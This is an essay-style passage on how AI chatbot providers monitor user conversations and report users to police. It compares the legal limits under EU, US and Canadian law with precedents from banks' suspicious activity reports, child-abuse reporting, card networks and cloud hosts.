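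**Purpose limitation** requires a company to collect data for specified purposes and not reuse it in ways incompatible with them. A provider that tells users it checks conversations for abuse can do that, but it could hardly sell the resulting flags to an insurer. The GDPR presumes that statistical use is compatible with the original purpose, given proper safeguards. Its preamble adds that nobody should use the statistics to support decisions about a particular person. The research version of Anthropic's Clio fits that limit better than the safety version, because staff can use the safety version to trace individual accounts.

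The GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous statistics, so the provider can give them to a health agency or publish them. A cluster description that reveals one patient's illness would not be anonymous.

Every use of personal data also needs **a legal basis**. Consent is a poor basis for safety monitoring, because a dangerous user could withdraw it. A legal obligation is a valid basis where a law such as Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires a report. Otherwise a provider will usually rely on its "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the user's rights.

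EU sources conflict somewhat on whether helping the police counts as a legitimate interest. Under the GDPR's preamble, a company has a legitimate interest in reporting a possible crime or a threat to public security in an individual case, unless a binding duty of secrecy forbids it. But in *Meta Platforms v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice said that a private company cannot in principle rely on an interest in sharing data with law enforcement, because that interest is unrelated to its business. The two can probably be reconciled, since the preamble covers a crime that a company comes across, while the judgment concerned Facebook's collection of data on a huge scale. If so, a provider has a stronger legal case when it monitors to stop misuse of its own service and refers the occasional dangerous user than when it monitors in order to supply the police.

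Another legal basis covers data use that is necessary to protect someone's life. In the same judgment, the court refused to let a social network rely on this basis in an abstract and pre-emptive way. The basis therefore fits an emergency referral much better than it fits scanning everyone's conversations.

The GDPR sets stricter rules for sensitive data, including information about health, sex life, religion and political opinions. A company needs an extra exception to use this data, such as explicit consent or the need to protect someone's life. Legitimate interests do not qualify. The exception for protecting life applies only when the person is physically or legally unable to consent, which may not be true of a user who is typing messages. A classifier that labels someone as suicidal arguably creates health data, so the GDPR's strictest rules cover the kind of monitoring that might help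 users most.

This has already affected social media. Facebook began scanning posts for signs of suicide risk in 2017 but left out the EU. Instagram introduced similar detection there in November 2020 but, the BBC reported, without the human review and referral to emergency services that it used elsewhere. Member states can pass laws that permit such work in the public interest. Without such a law, a provider has to choose between taking a legal risk and giving its European users a weaker safeguard.

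### When a government compels the search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't restrict private companies, so OpenAI can search its own servers for rule-breakers without a warrant. But if the government forces a company to search, a court may treat the company as the government's agent. The search would then generally require a warrant, and the court could exclude any evidence found without one.

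Strong government encouragement may be enough to bring a private company's search under the Fourth Amendment. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests that federal rules allowed railways to carry out but did not require. The government had removed legal obstacles to the tests and claimed a right to see the results.

A company's own search can lead to a warrantless government search, as it did in *United States v. Ackerman* (2016). AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an email with a hash of known child sexual abuse material. AOL sent the email and all four images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the clearing house that receives such reports from American providers. An analyst there opened the email and looked at every image without a warrant. A federal appeals court,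 in an opinion by Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, decided that NCMEC was a government entity or at least a government agent. The court also found that NCMEC had searched further than AOL, whose software had matched only one image and whose staff had opened nothing. The defendant eventually lost because the courts found that the analyst had relied on the law in good faith.

AOL didn't need a warrant for its own scanning. American law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material when they find it but doesn't require them to look for it, and courts have repeatedly relied on that distinction. If a law ordered AI providers to scan conversations for threats, that distinction would no longer apply, and people caught by the scans could ask a court to throw out the evidence.

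The case also matters for voluntary referrals. The police can generally repeat a search that a private company has already made, but they can't extend it. If OpenAI's reviewers read 40 messages and send them to the FBI, an agent can read those 40 without a warrant. If the company also attaches two years of chats that nobody has opened, the agent may need a warrant to read those, unless an emergency is too urgent to wait for one.

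Van Dort's proposed tipline could have the same problem. A public body that opened automatically flagged conversations before anyone at the provider had read them would look a lot like NCMEC opening the other three images. Having the provider's staff read them first would reduce this risk and remove false alarms. All of this assumes that people have a constitutional right to privacy in what they tell a chatbot, which the Supreme Court has not decided.

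### The same problem in Canada

Section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects people against unreasonable search or seizure. The justice department's statement on how Bill C-34 affects Charter rights, tabled in the House of Commons on October 19, 2026, lists section 8 among the rights the bill engages. The statement's general test is that a law authorising a search must strike an appropriate balance between privacy and the state's interest, and intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary.

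Geist (2026) notes in *Making the Case Against Its Own Bill* that most of the statement repeats the one for Bill C-63, an earlier online harms bill, and that the new analysis is about age checks and the ban on social media for under-16s. This makes the statement a weak basis for judging chatbot rules. The Logic reported that earlier versions of the legislation dealt mainly with social media, while chatbots involve much more intimate content.

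Section 12 of the bill before Canada's House of Commons states that the bill does not require companies to search proactively for "harmful content". Yet section 51 requires a chatbot to interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill someone, and software can't do that without checking what every user writes. Hannaford (2026) makes this point in a report for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, an advocacy group that wants Parliament to reject the bill. He is wrong, however, that section 51 makes companies refer conversations to crisis services. It requires them to direct the user to a service, so the conversation need not leave the company. Section 8 of the Charter limits the state, and a check that only shows the user a phone number gives the state no information.

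The bill's non-binding guidelines on notifying the RCMP are a harder case. To decide whether someone acted as the state's agent, Canadian courts ask whether the search would have happened in the same way without the state's involvement. OpenAI was already reviewing violent conversations before the bill existed, so it probably wouldn't count as a state agent. A company that hired its first reviewers only to apply the guidelines might.

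The bill also lets regulations add measures for users who express violent intentions. If a regulation made notification compulsory, the constitutional question would become much more pressing. In his testimony, published as *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026), Geist raised the many issues that the bill leaves to regulation.

Canadian courts are stricter than American ones about material that a company hands over willingly. In *R. v. Spencer* (2014), which Hannaford cites, the Supreme Court of Canada held that the police needed a warrant to get a subscriber's identity from an internet company, even if the company was willing to give it. In *R. v. Cole* (2012), a school board lawfully found images on a teacher's laptop and gave the laptop to the police, who still needed a warrant to search it. Canadian law makes exceptions for emergencies, so the RCMP could act at once on an urgent referral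 from OpenAI, but it might need a judge's permission before going through everything else the company had sent.

### Who else can get the records

Even if a provider keeps conversations only to catch attackers, police and opposing lawyers can ask for them. The table combines OpenAI's report for late 2025 with the early 2026 counts in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

| Government request | Received, July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure | Accounts disclosed | Received, January–June 2026 |
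|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account records without content | 224 | 146 | 307 | 620 |
| Content of conversations | 75 | 62 | 84 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 1 | 28 |

The total rose from 309 to 794 from one half-year to the next, but few people were affected. In late 2025 OpenAI disclosed data from fewer than 400 accounts, about one for every two million weekly users. These figures leave out American national security demands, which OpenAI is allowed to report only as a range, here 0 to 249.

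OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of the ten emergency requests, and did not say why it disclosed none for the other nine. The police may have asked about people without accounts or failed to show that there was an emergency.

Police can also use innocent prompts to identify someone. In October 2025, Forbes reported what it called the first known American warrant for data about whoever had typed particular ChatGPT prompts. The suspect, thought to run a child abuse website, had told an undercover agent about some of his prompts, including one about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from *Star Trek*. The prompts had no evident connection with the alleged crime, but they could help link him to an account.

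Privacy regulators may also need to see private records to find out whether a company handled them properly. In October 2026, The Canadian Press reported that British Columbia's privacy commissioner had ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about the Tumbler Ridge attack and that the company was contesting the order.

### Deleted chats in the New York Times case

The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for using its articles to train models. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, because the Times and other publishers thought the logs might show ChatGPT reproducing their work. The order covered chats that users had deleted. Someone who deleted a conversation in mid-May could have expected it to be gone by mid-June, but OpenAI still had it in September.

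OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on September 26, 2025. In November, the judge ordered the company to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A district judge upheld that order in January 2026 over OpenAI's objection that more than 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant to the case.

The preservation order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero data retention. OpenAI fought the order and lost, so even customers who trust the provider have a good reason to want zero data retention. A provider may intend to keep data for only 30 days, but a court can order it to keep the data longer. The 30 days of storage that Anthropic now requires for its strongest models carry the same risk.

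### The ruling on the Tumbler Ridge logs

The ruling of December 3, 2026, in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits concerned publishing the conversations, which goes further than disclosing them to the other side. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) gives the judge's reasons. OpenAI had cited the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law in arguing for secrecy, but neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for it, and the province opposed it. The judge added that for more than a month no person or body in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest, and that media reports had already made many of the conversations public.

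She also refused the plaintiffs' request to black out possible sexual content involving a minor, because she considered those exchanges central to the cases.

OpenAI was the only party arguing for the dead user's privacy, but secrecy would also have spared the company embarrassment. A court can't easily separate concern for the user from self-interest. The same difficulty will arise whenever a user's conversations are also evidence about the product, so a living user might want someone other than the provider to argue for their privacy.

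### Should conversations with AI be privileged?

In June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the preservation order, Sam Altman proposed an "AI privilege". He wrote that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. A privilege is a rule that usually keeps certain confidential communications out of legal proceedings unless the client or patient agrees to reveal them.

The evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore set out four conditions for recognising one, which Canadian courts still apply to new cases:

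1. The people involved expected the communication to stay confidential.
2. Confidentiality is essential to the relationship.
3. Society wants to foster that relationship.
4. Disclosure would damage the relationship more than it would help the court reach the right result.

A request for a lasagne recipe fails the second condition. Someone who uses a chatbot as a therapist has a better case, but may fail the first condition because providers tell users that staff can read flagged conversations. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), the federal judge Jed Rakoff refused to protect documents that a defendant in a fraud case had prepared with Claude, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose users' data to the authorities. A provider that openly reserves the right to warn the police may therefore weaken its users' legal claim to confidentiality in cases where nobody is in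 danger. A statute could fix this by protecting conversations even if the provider reviews them for safety.

Such a privilege need not stop referrals. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapy but noted that the privilege would have to give way if only a therapist's disclosure could avert a serious threat. A law on AI could include a similar exception.

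Who would control the privilege matters more. If OpenAI could invoke it, the company might be able to withhold the conversations that the Tumbler Ridge families need to show what ChatGPT told the shooter. If the privilege belonged to the user, with an exception for claims about the product's behaviour, it would protect people who confide in a chatbot without protecting the company from those claims. Altman's analogy supports this version, since medical privilege exists for the patient's benefit.

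### Do people hold back when they think someone is watching?

Critics of monitoring predict a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful subjects because they fear being watched. The best evidence on this effect comes from other technologies.

Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examined monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects over 32 months. Midway through that period, in June 2013, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Views had been rising and stood at about 3 million a month just before the leaks. They fell to about 2.2 million within two months and were still below 2.5 million more than a year later. Articles on less sensitive subjects showed no comparable fall. Some of the fall may have been a return to normal, since the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably increased interest in terrorism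 just before the leaks.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches in the United States and 40 of its trading partners around the same date. They had people rate how embarrassing each search term would be and how likely it was to cause trouble with the government. The terms rated highly on both measures lost the most traffic, and part of the decline was in searches about health. This suggests that people who feel watched may also avoid subjects that don't interest the police.

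In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gale Lucas and colleagues tested something closer to a chatbot. They had 239 adults talk about their health with an animated interviewer on a screen, telling some that it was automatic and others that a person was controlling it. Participants who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of revealing things about themselves, and observers rated them as more willing to do so. Much of a chatbot's appeal as a confidant may therefore depend on the belief that no person is listening, and a well-publicised referral undermines that belief.

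None of these studies gives a figure that applies directly to ChatGPT or Claude. The Snowden leaks concerned governments and dominated the news for months, while probably few users have heard of the arrest in Bonita Springs. Lucas's participants thought someone was listening live, whereas a provider's staff read only a small fraction of conversations. But a chat reveals much more than a visit to a Wikipedia page, and it may be linked to the user's name and bank card.

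OpenAI's 2025 estimate implied that about 1.2 million users a week showed possible signs of suicidal planning. If even 5% of them stopped mentioning it, that would be 60,000 people a week. Whether they would be worse off depends on whether the chatbot would have helped them, and chatbots have been badly inconsistent in such cases.

Providers could measure this themselves by counting conversations about violent thoughts before and after a widely reported arrest, and comparing the trend with the trend in conversations about cooking. They already have aggregate tools that could do this without anyone reading the chats.

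### The civil-liberties case and the safety case

Techdirt, a technology blog that often writes about civil liberties, criticised OpenAI's referral policy in September 2025, shortly after the parents of a 16-year-old sued the company over his suicide. It argued that such lawsuits lead companies to find "more ways to shift risk and monitor users" rather than giving them better judgment. It also doubted that OpenAI's staff could tell when a police visit would make things worse, since some suicidal people provoke officers into shooting them. Hannaford similarly predicts, without offering measurements, that heavy penalties and unclear duties will lead companies to retain, monitor and disclose more, and that Canadians will avoid sensitive subjects.

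Events have partly supported the prediction about companies. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI promised to expand detection and stay in closer contact with the police. But Techdirt's preferred answer, better mental health care, does little to protect someone a user has already chosen as a target.

People like the Florida man's ex-girlfriend are central to the safety case. She never agreed to OpenAI's terms and had no say in how long it kept his messages, yet she had more at stake than he or OpenAI did. Monitoring also intrudes less than the word "surveillance" suggests, because software checks most conversations and no person ever reads them. If anyone could get zero data retention on request, the people with the most to hide would be among the first to ask for it.

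Civil libertarians and safety teams disagree mainly about storing ordinary, unflagged conversations in case they later turn out to be part of a pattern. A civil libertarian can accept that a provider should keep a flagged threat, such as a detailed plan to kill a named person, and a safety team gains little from keeping everybody's recipes. Storing unflagged conversations helps expose spy rings and can clear an innocent user, for instance by showing that a murder plot began as a screenplay. But a court can order the provider to preserve the stored conversations or hand them over.

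Storing less data for safety monitoring would protect privacy more in some products than in others. In the consumer apps, most of what a court could obtain is saved chat history, which providers keep because users want to return to it. Ending safety storage there would remove only temporary chats and chats the user had recently deleted. But OpenAI keeps ordinary API requests mainly to monitor for abuse, so business customers and their users have the most to gain from ending that storage.

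## What banks, payment companies and cloud hosts have done with alarming knowledge

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires American banks to keep records about their customers and report some of that information to the government, so banks can't protect customers' privacy by storing less, as an AI provider can. Banks therefore have long experience with the kind of duty that some people want for AI providers. Card networks and cloud companies have mostly had to decide for themselves when a customer's conduct was bad enough to act on.

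### How a suspicious activity report works

A bank that suspects a transaction involves crime must file a confidential suspicious activity report. Suppose a florist who usually deposits about $2,000 a week brings in $9,500 in cash on each of four days. Banks automatically report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so she may be trying to stay under that limit. The bank's software flags the deposits, and an employee looks into them.

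The federal rule, *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* in the eCFR, applies to transactions totaling at least $5,000. The bank must file a report if it has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime or that the customer is evading the reporting rules. It must also report a transaction that is out of character for the customer if the bank can find no reasonable explanation.

If the florist produces invoices for a run of large weddings, the bank can close the case. Otherwise it must file a suspicious activity report within 30 days of first noticing the suspicious facts, or within 60 if it had no suspect then. If the matter needs immediate attention, the bank must also phone the police. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, which keeps it in a database that 464 government agencies can search.

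The bank must not tell the florist about the report, and its staff must refuse to reveal that the report exists, even under a court subpoena. Morrison Foerster's *Regulators Clarify* (2026) explains that a suspect who knew might destroy evidence, move the money or flee, and that banks might be less willing to file reports if customers could find out. In September 2026, regulators confirmed that a bank may still discuss the underlying facts with a customer. It can ask the florist where the cash came from, or tell her that it froze her account over suspected fraud, even if she could guess from this that it filed a report.

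Federal law protects the bank and its staff from lawsuits over the report. The law firm Gunster warns that this protection has limits, and courts disagree about whether the bank must have suspected the customer in good faith.

Some of this design would suit AI providers. A single recipient sees reports from every company, and the rule describes what counts as suspicious, so companies don't have to invent their own tests. The 30-day deadline would work for a spam network but could be too late for a user who has named a day for an attack, so the duty to phone the police would matter much more. Secrecy fits less well because a provider normally bans a dangerous user, which alerts them. Secrecy also prevents a harmless person from correcting a mistake in a report that agencies may consult for years.

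The evidence is also very different. A payment is a real event with an amount and a recipient, while a conversation may be fiction. The $5,000 minimum means banks don't have to report trivial sums, but nobody can set a comparable minimum for violence in a chat. The florist can show her invoices, but a novelist who has asked a chatbot about poisons may have only an unfinished draft to show.

### How many reports anyone uses

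Financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (about 13,000 a day) in the year to September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

The Bank Policy Institute represents large American banks. Its survey, *Getting to Effectiveness*, found that in 2017 the participating banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports. Among banks that kept track, a median of only 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement.

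FinCEN's figures look much better. In 88.6% of the investigations that the criminal division of the US tax authority opened in fiscal year 2025, the main suspect appeared in at least one report filed under the Act. But only 11.7% of the investigations began with such a report. These are shares of investigations, whereas the bank survey's 4% is a share of reports. Most reports lead nowhere, but an investigator who already has a suspect will often find something useful in the database. The 4% figure also understates use, because an agent can read a report without contacting the bank.

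Better evidence would require agencies to record which bank reports helped them. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), a review by Congress's audit office, found that they usually don't. FinCEN therefore can't tell banks which reports were worth sending, and banks have little way to improve them. AI providers that refer users to the police could easily face the same lack of feedback.

Banks file cash reports automatically, without having to judge whether a transaction is suspicious. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies had looked up only about 5.4% of those filed from 2014 to 2023 through FinCEN's search portal. In the bank survey, an average of 0.44% of cash reports led to a follow-up, compared with the median of 4% for suspicious activity reports. Comparing an average with a median is imprecise, but a ninefold gap suggests that human judgment makes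 reports much more useful. That counts against any scheme in which AI providers would forward their classifiers' flags without anyone reading them first.

Judgment takes a lot of time, though. A later survey by the Bank Policy Institute put the average at 21.41 hours per report, about ten times FinCEN's estimate, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. Banks benefit from a high figure, but they fairly complain that FinCEN left out the work of reviewing alerts and investigating cases.

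The banking system includes two other channels that AI companies might copy. In one, the government asks banks whether they hold accounts for people it already suspects, on credible evidence, of terrorism or money laundering. In fiscal year 2025, it named 6,883 people and received 64,259 positive responses. A similar channel could let police ask AI providers whether they had banned someone already under investigation for threats. This would avoid much of the base-rate problem, because the search would begin with a suspect instead of a billion users. It would not help with someone like Jesse Van Rootselaar unless police were already investigating her.

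The other channel lets banks share information with each other. Congress created it after the September 11, 2001 attacks to help find terrorists and money launderers. Pape (2026) reports in *9/11 inspired counterterrorism. Now we have counter-fraud* that, by FinCEN's count, less than half of what banks now share concerns terrorism or money laundering, and most of it concerns fraud. In fiscal year 2025, more than 65,000 suspicious activity reports mentioned this sharing, but only about 80 of those concerned terrorism. Fraud is worth stopping, but if AI companies set up a channel to share warnings about mass shooters, they should expect people to use it mainly for more common offences.

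### The "crying wolf" model

Banks have a strong incentive to report too much, because regulators fine them for missing a case but not for reporting an innocent customer. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models what happens when the fines get too high.

In the model, a bank pays to check a transaction and receives an imperfect signal of whether it is money laundering. The bank can't pass on everything it knows, so the government learns only whether the bank filed a report. The government then decides how hard to investigate, and it fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report. If the fine is low, the bank has no reason to check anything. If it is moderate, the bank checks transactions and reports only those that look suspicious. If it is very high, the bank reports everything to be safe, and the government can no longer learn anything from a report.

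This invented example uses the equations in Takáts's 2006 draft to show the size of the effect. A bank handles 10,000 transactions, 100 of them money laundering. Its signal about each transaction is right 90% of the time, so 90 laundering transactions and 990 innocent ones look suspicious. The government can investigate 600 transactions, and each investigation reveals whether the transaction was laundering.

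| | Bank reports only what looks suspicious | Bank reports everything |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1,080 | 10,000 |
| Share of reports that concern laundering | 8.3% | 1% |
| Investigations of reported transactions | 540 | 600 |
| Investigations of unreported transactions | 60 | None |
| Launderers caught | 45 | 6 |

The government does the same amount of work in both cases but catches 45 launderers in one and six in the other. It would also catch six by choosing transactions at random, without any reports from the bank.

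The bank's choice depends on the size of the fine. A transaction that looks innocent has about a one in 892 chance of being laundering, and the government investigates about one in 149 unreported transactions. Not reporting an innocent-looking transaction therefore has about a one in 133,000 chance of leading to a fine. If filing a report costs $50, the bank will report everything once the fine exceeds about $6.6 million. If checking a transaction costs $1, the bank will check only if the fine is at least about $106,000. If the fine is between those two amounts, the bank will report selectively.

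Takáts also concluded that fines should be lower for more harmful crimes. The government investigates these crimes harder, which makes a missed case more likely to come to light, so the bank already has more reason to report. If every missed case in the example came to light, the fine that makes the bank report everything would fall from $6.6 million to about $45,000. This reasoning applies strongly to AI providers, because police and journalists will almost certainly look for the attacker's chatbot account after a mass shooting.

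The evidence for the model is mixed. Takáts's draft shows that FinCEN's fines for failures to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004, while banks filed many more reports. Federal prosecutions for money laundering fell after peaking in 1999. Prosecutors may have had other priorities, especially after 2001, so these trends don't prove much. But FinCEN complained in 2005 that banks were filing reports whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

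In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) used better data to compare Italian banks before and after inspections. They found that inspections led to more reports, and not just more low-quality ones. This is consistent with Takáts's model, which predicts that pressure helps up to a point, and suggests that the inspected banks had not yet reached that point.

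Takáts's assumption that the government learns only whether a report exists is also too strict for modern banking. Agencies searched FinCEN's data more than 63 million times in fiscal year 2025, often because they already had a name. Extra reports do limited damage in a database that people search by name, but much more when somebody has to read every report the same day, as warnings about violent users require.

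To stop excessive reporting, Takáts proposes lower fines, a fine-free period for banks that report well, and a fee for each report, which the government could return to the industry as a whole. The fee would work badly for threats of violence, because a company might hesitate to pay for a warning that could save someone's life. Publishing how many of each provider's referrals were justified would also discourage careless reports, without charging for good ones.

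### Regulators now want fewer and better reports

American regulators now accept part of this view. In October 2025, FinCEN (2025) and the banking agencies told banks that deposits close to $10,000 don't by themselves require a report. The florist's bank would need some reason to think she was avoiding the limit. Banks also don't have to review a customer separately after each report, or record why they decided not to file one.

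In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed a broader change that would let banks direct more of their effort to higher-risk customers. Once a bank had set up a proper programme, regulators could take certain actions against it only for the most serious failures. FinCEN concedes in the proposal that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction, as quoted in JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. According to the accounting firm BDO (2026), the Federal Reserve issued its own version in July, without the duty to consult FinCEN before a major action against a bank. FinCEN's overhaul was still a proposal in late October, when *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) covered a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker.

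In 2020, GAO published an estimate that doubling the $5,000 reporting minimum would have cut suspicious activity reports by 21% in 2018. Law enforcement agencies feared that having less information would harm their investigations. But an expert quoted by Thomson Reuters in April 2026 expects AI agents to help banks file more reports, though not necessarily better ones.

Judging a company by its whole programme also makes sense for AI, since even a careful provider with hundreds of millions of users will miss some attackers. But AI providers should record why they decide against a report, even though banks don't have to. Writing down the reason takes little effort in the few cases that reach senior staff. Colleagues can then challenge the decision, and the company can find the case again if its threshold changes.

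### Reports of child sexual abuse material

US law (18 U.S.C. 2258A) requires an online provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the clearing house, NCMEC, as soon as reasonably possible. Providers don't have to search for it. In 2024 Congress extended the reporting duty to child sex trafficking and the enticement of children, and raised the maximum fine for a large provider's first knowing failure to report to $850,000.

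The number of reports OpenAI files has increased greatly. The table's figures come from Wired for 2024, OpenAI's *Report on Child Safety Reporting* for 2025, and OpenAI's transparency page for 2026.

| Period | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

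Reports rose 79-fold in the first year and by another 69% in the second. OpenAI told Wired that it had expanded its review capacity in late 2024, that more of its products now accepted images, and that it had more users. Weekly users had roughly quadrupled in a year, which explains only a small part of the first increase.

The figures also depend on how OpenAI files its reports. In the first year, the amount of content reported rose 23-fold, but the number of reports rose much more because OpenAI went from including several items in each report to about one. OpenAI may also report the same user or image more than once, and the totals include follow-up reports. The increase therefore reflects OpenAI's detection and reporting practices more than the number of its users who are abusing children.

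The number of reports matters less than what NCMEC and the police can do with them. In April 2024, Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford published *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, based on interviews with people at platforms, NCMEC and police forces. They found that officers had far too many reports and couldn't tell which were urgent. A report that would lead to a man who was abusing a child could look much the same as one that would lead to nothing. Many reports lacked basic information about the suspect. Estimates of the share of reports that led to an arrest in the United States ranged from about 5% to 8%.

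Some of this has since improved. Reports to NCMEC fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because NCMEC began letting platforms combine reports about the same incident. But AI companies have created a new problem. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that NCMEC had received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, most of them from Amazon, which had found the material while scanning data for training its models. NCMEC said it couldn't act on Amazon's reports because the company did not say where the material came from.

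OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (April 2026) recommends that providers combine reports by user or incident, mark the urgent ones, have a person review a case before reporting it, and include enough of a conversation to show what it means. This is good advice, and much of it would also suit referrals about violence. OpenAI's own reports still averaged about one item each over the first half of 2026.

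Lawmakers could borrow the clearing house, the standard form and the duty to report without a duty to search, but the certainty of the evidence would be much harder to copy. An image that matches a known hash is almost always abuse material, and possessing it is normally a crime in itself. Writing a description of a shooting usually isn't a crime, and the description proves nothing until somebody has worked out why the user wrote it. OpenAI wants state laws to cover attempts to produce abuse material even when the model refuses, which would make some prompts criminal on their own. If lawmakers extended that approach to violence, crime writers would soon be breaking the law.

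### Pornhub and the card networks

Mastercard and Visa had no duty to report anything about Pornhub, a pornography site that accepted their cards. On December 4, 2020, the New York Times columnist Nicholas Kristof described videos on the site that showed the rape and abuse of children. Both networks opened investigations. On December 10, Mastercard said it had confirmed illegal content on the site and ended the use of its cards there. Visa suspended payments the same day while it continued to investigate. Within days, Pornhub removed all videos from unverified uploaders, which made up most of its library.

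Victims had demanded the change for years, and the card networks were able to force it in ten days because very few companies can process card payments worldwide. But the networks hadn't discovered the problem themselves, since a card record shows that someone bought a subscription, not what is in the videos. An AI provider can often see the content that passes through a business customer's app, so it has less excuse for waiting until a newspaper reports a problem. It also has less leverage, because the customer can usually switch to another model.

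Performers who had broken no rules also lost income when card payments stopped. In 2021 Mastercard replaced ad hoc decisions with a standing rule that adult sites must verify the age and identity of the people in their videos and deal with complaints within seven business days. An AI provider could likewise publish conditions for companies that build companion chatbots or dating apps, so that honest customers know what will get them cut off.

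Campaigners have since lobbied payment companies over lawful material too. In July 2025, after one such campaign, the game shops Steam and Itch.io removed or hid many adult games. Mastercard denied that it had evaluated any game or required the restrictions. Developers whose games disappeared could not easily find out which company had made the decision. An app's users could face the same problem if its owner blocks a subject for fear of losing access to a model.

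### Parler and Amazon

Parler, a social network popular with supporters of President Trump, ran on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. On January 9, 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS told Parler it would suspend its account the next day. AWS said it had reported 98 posts to Parler over several weeks that clearly encouraged violence, and that Parler had no effective way to handle them. Parler went offline and sued. On January 21 a federal judge refused to order AWS to restore the service, and Parler returned in February with another host.

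AWS based its case on posts that users had published and on its correspondence with a customer, so journalists and the court could examine the evidence. An AI provider that drops a customer because of private conversations can't offer the same proof without exposing the people who wrote them.

AWS also cut off everyone on Parler, including people who had never posted a threat. An AI provider could be more selective if its business customer uses safety identifiers.

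In March 2021, Parler told Congress that it had referred violent content to the FBI more than 50 times in the weeks before the attack. Parler was defending itself, but if the figure is right, the company was reporting some of its users to the FBI shortly before its host expelled it for tolerating them. A provider that finds threats in a business customer's traffic should therefore ask what the customer has already done about them, including whether it has told the police.

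### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store vast numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In May, the company had said that a review found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its products to harm people in Gaza.

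Microsoft opened a second review, with an outside law firm. Its president, Brad Smith, said the reviewers used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and staff messages, and did not read the customer's content. The records supported parts of the press reports, including how much storage the Israeli defence ministry used in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. On September 25, Microsoft disabled some storage and AI services for the unit but continued its other work for the ministry.

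Microsoft's case is the closest precedent for a customer with zero data retention. The provider still has billing records, support requests and emails with such a customer. Together these may be enough to test a specific accusation, but they are much less likely to prompt one. A storage bill can show that a customer keeps an enormous amount of data, but not that the data is phone calls. Microsoft needed journalists with inside sources to tell it what to look for.

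Microsoft also responded late. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the first article, more than six weeks before Microsoft acted. A company can end its own involvement by withdrawing a service, but the surveillance may continue elsewhere.

### Identity checks for cloud customers

Banks can file useful reports partly because they have to find out who their customers are. On January 19, 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to draft similar rules for American cloud companies. The aim was to stop foreign hackers from renting American computers under false names.

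The department published its proposal in January 2024. It would have required cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, collect their names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and make foreign resellers do the same. Companies would also have had to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked on January 20, 2025. The 2021 order remained in force, but the department had still not issued a final rule by the end of 2025.

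BDO reports that in August 2026 FinCEN also permanently exempted American companies from a related rule requiring them to report their owners, and said it would delete the information it had already collected on Americans.

The cloud proposal was awkward because a company can't tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them. It would probably not have covered businesses that only sell access to a model, since it was aimed at customers who run their own software on rented machines. A version for AI providers could make it harder for banned users to return under new email addresses and for resellers to pass off a dozen unrelated customers as one, which are both problems that providers describe in their own reports.

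Identity checks on consumer apps would require hundreds of millions of people to show identification before asking about a rash or a divorce, and some of those who most need to talk would stop. A provider could instead check only businesses that buy API access in large volumes or want its most capable models, which would help it trace resellers and organised groups. The provider still wouldn't know who is typing into a business customer's app unless the customer had checked that person's identity too.

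## Whether usage knowledge should feed public risk monitoring

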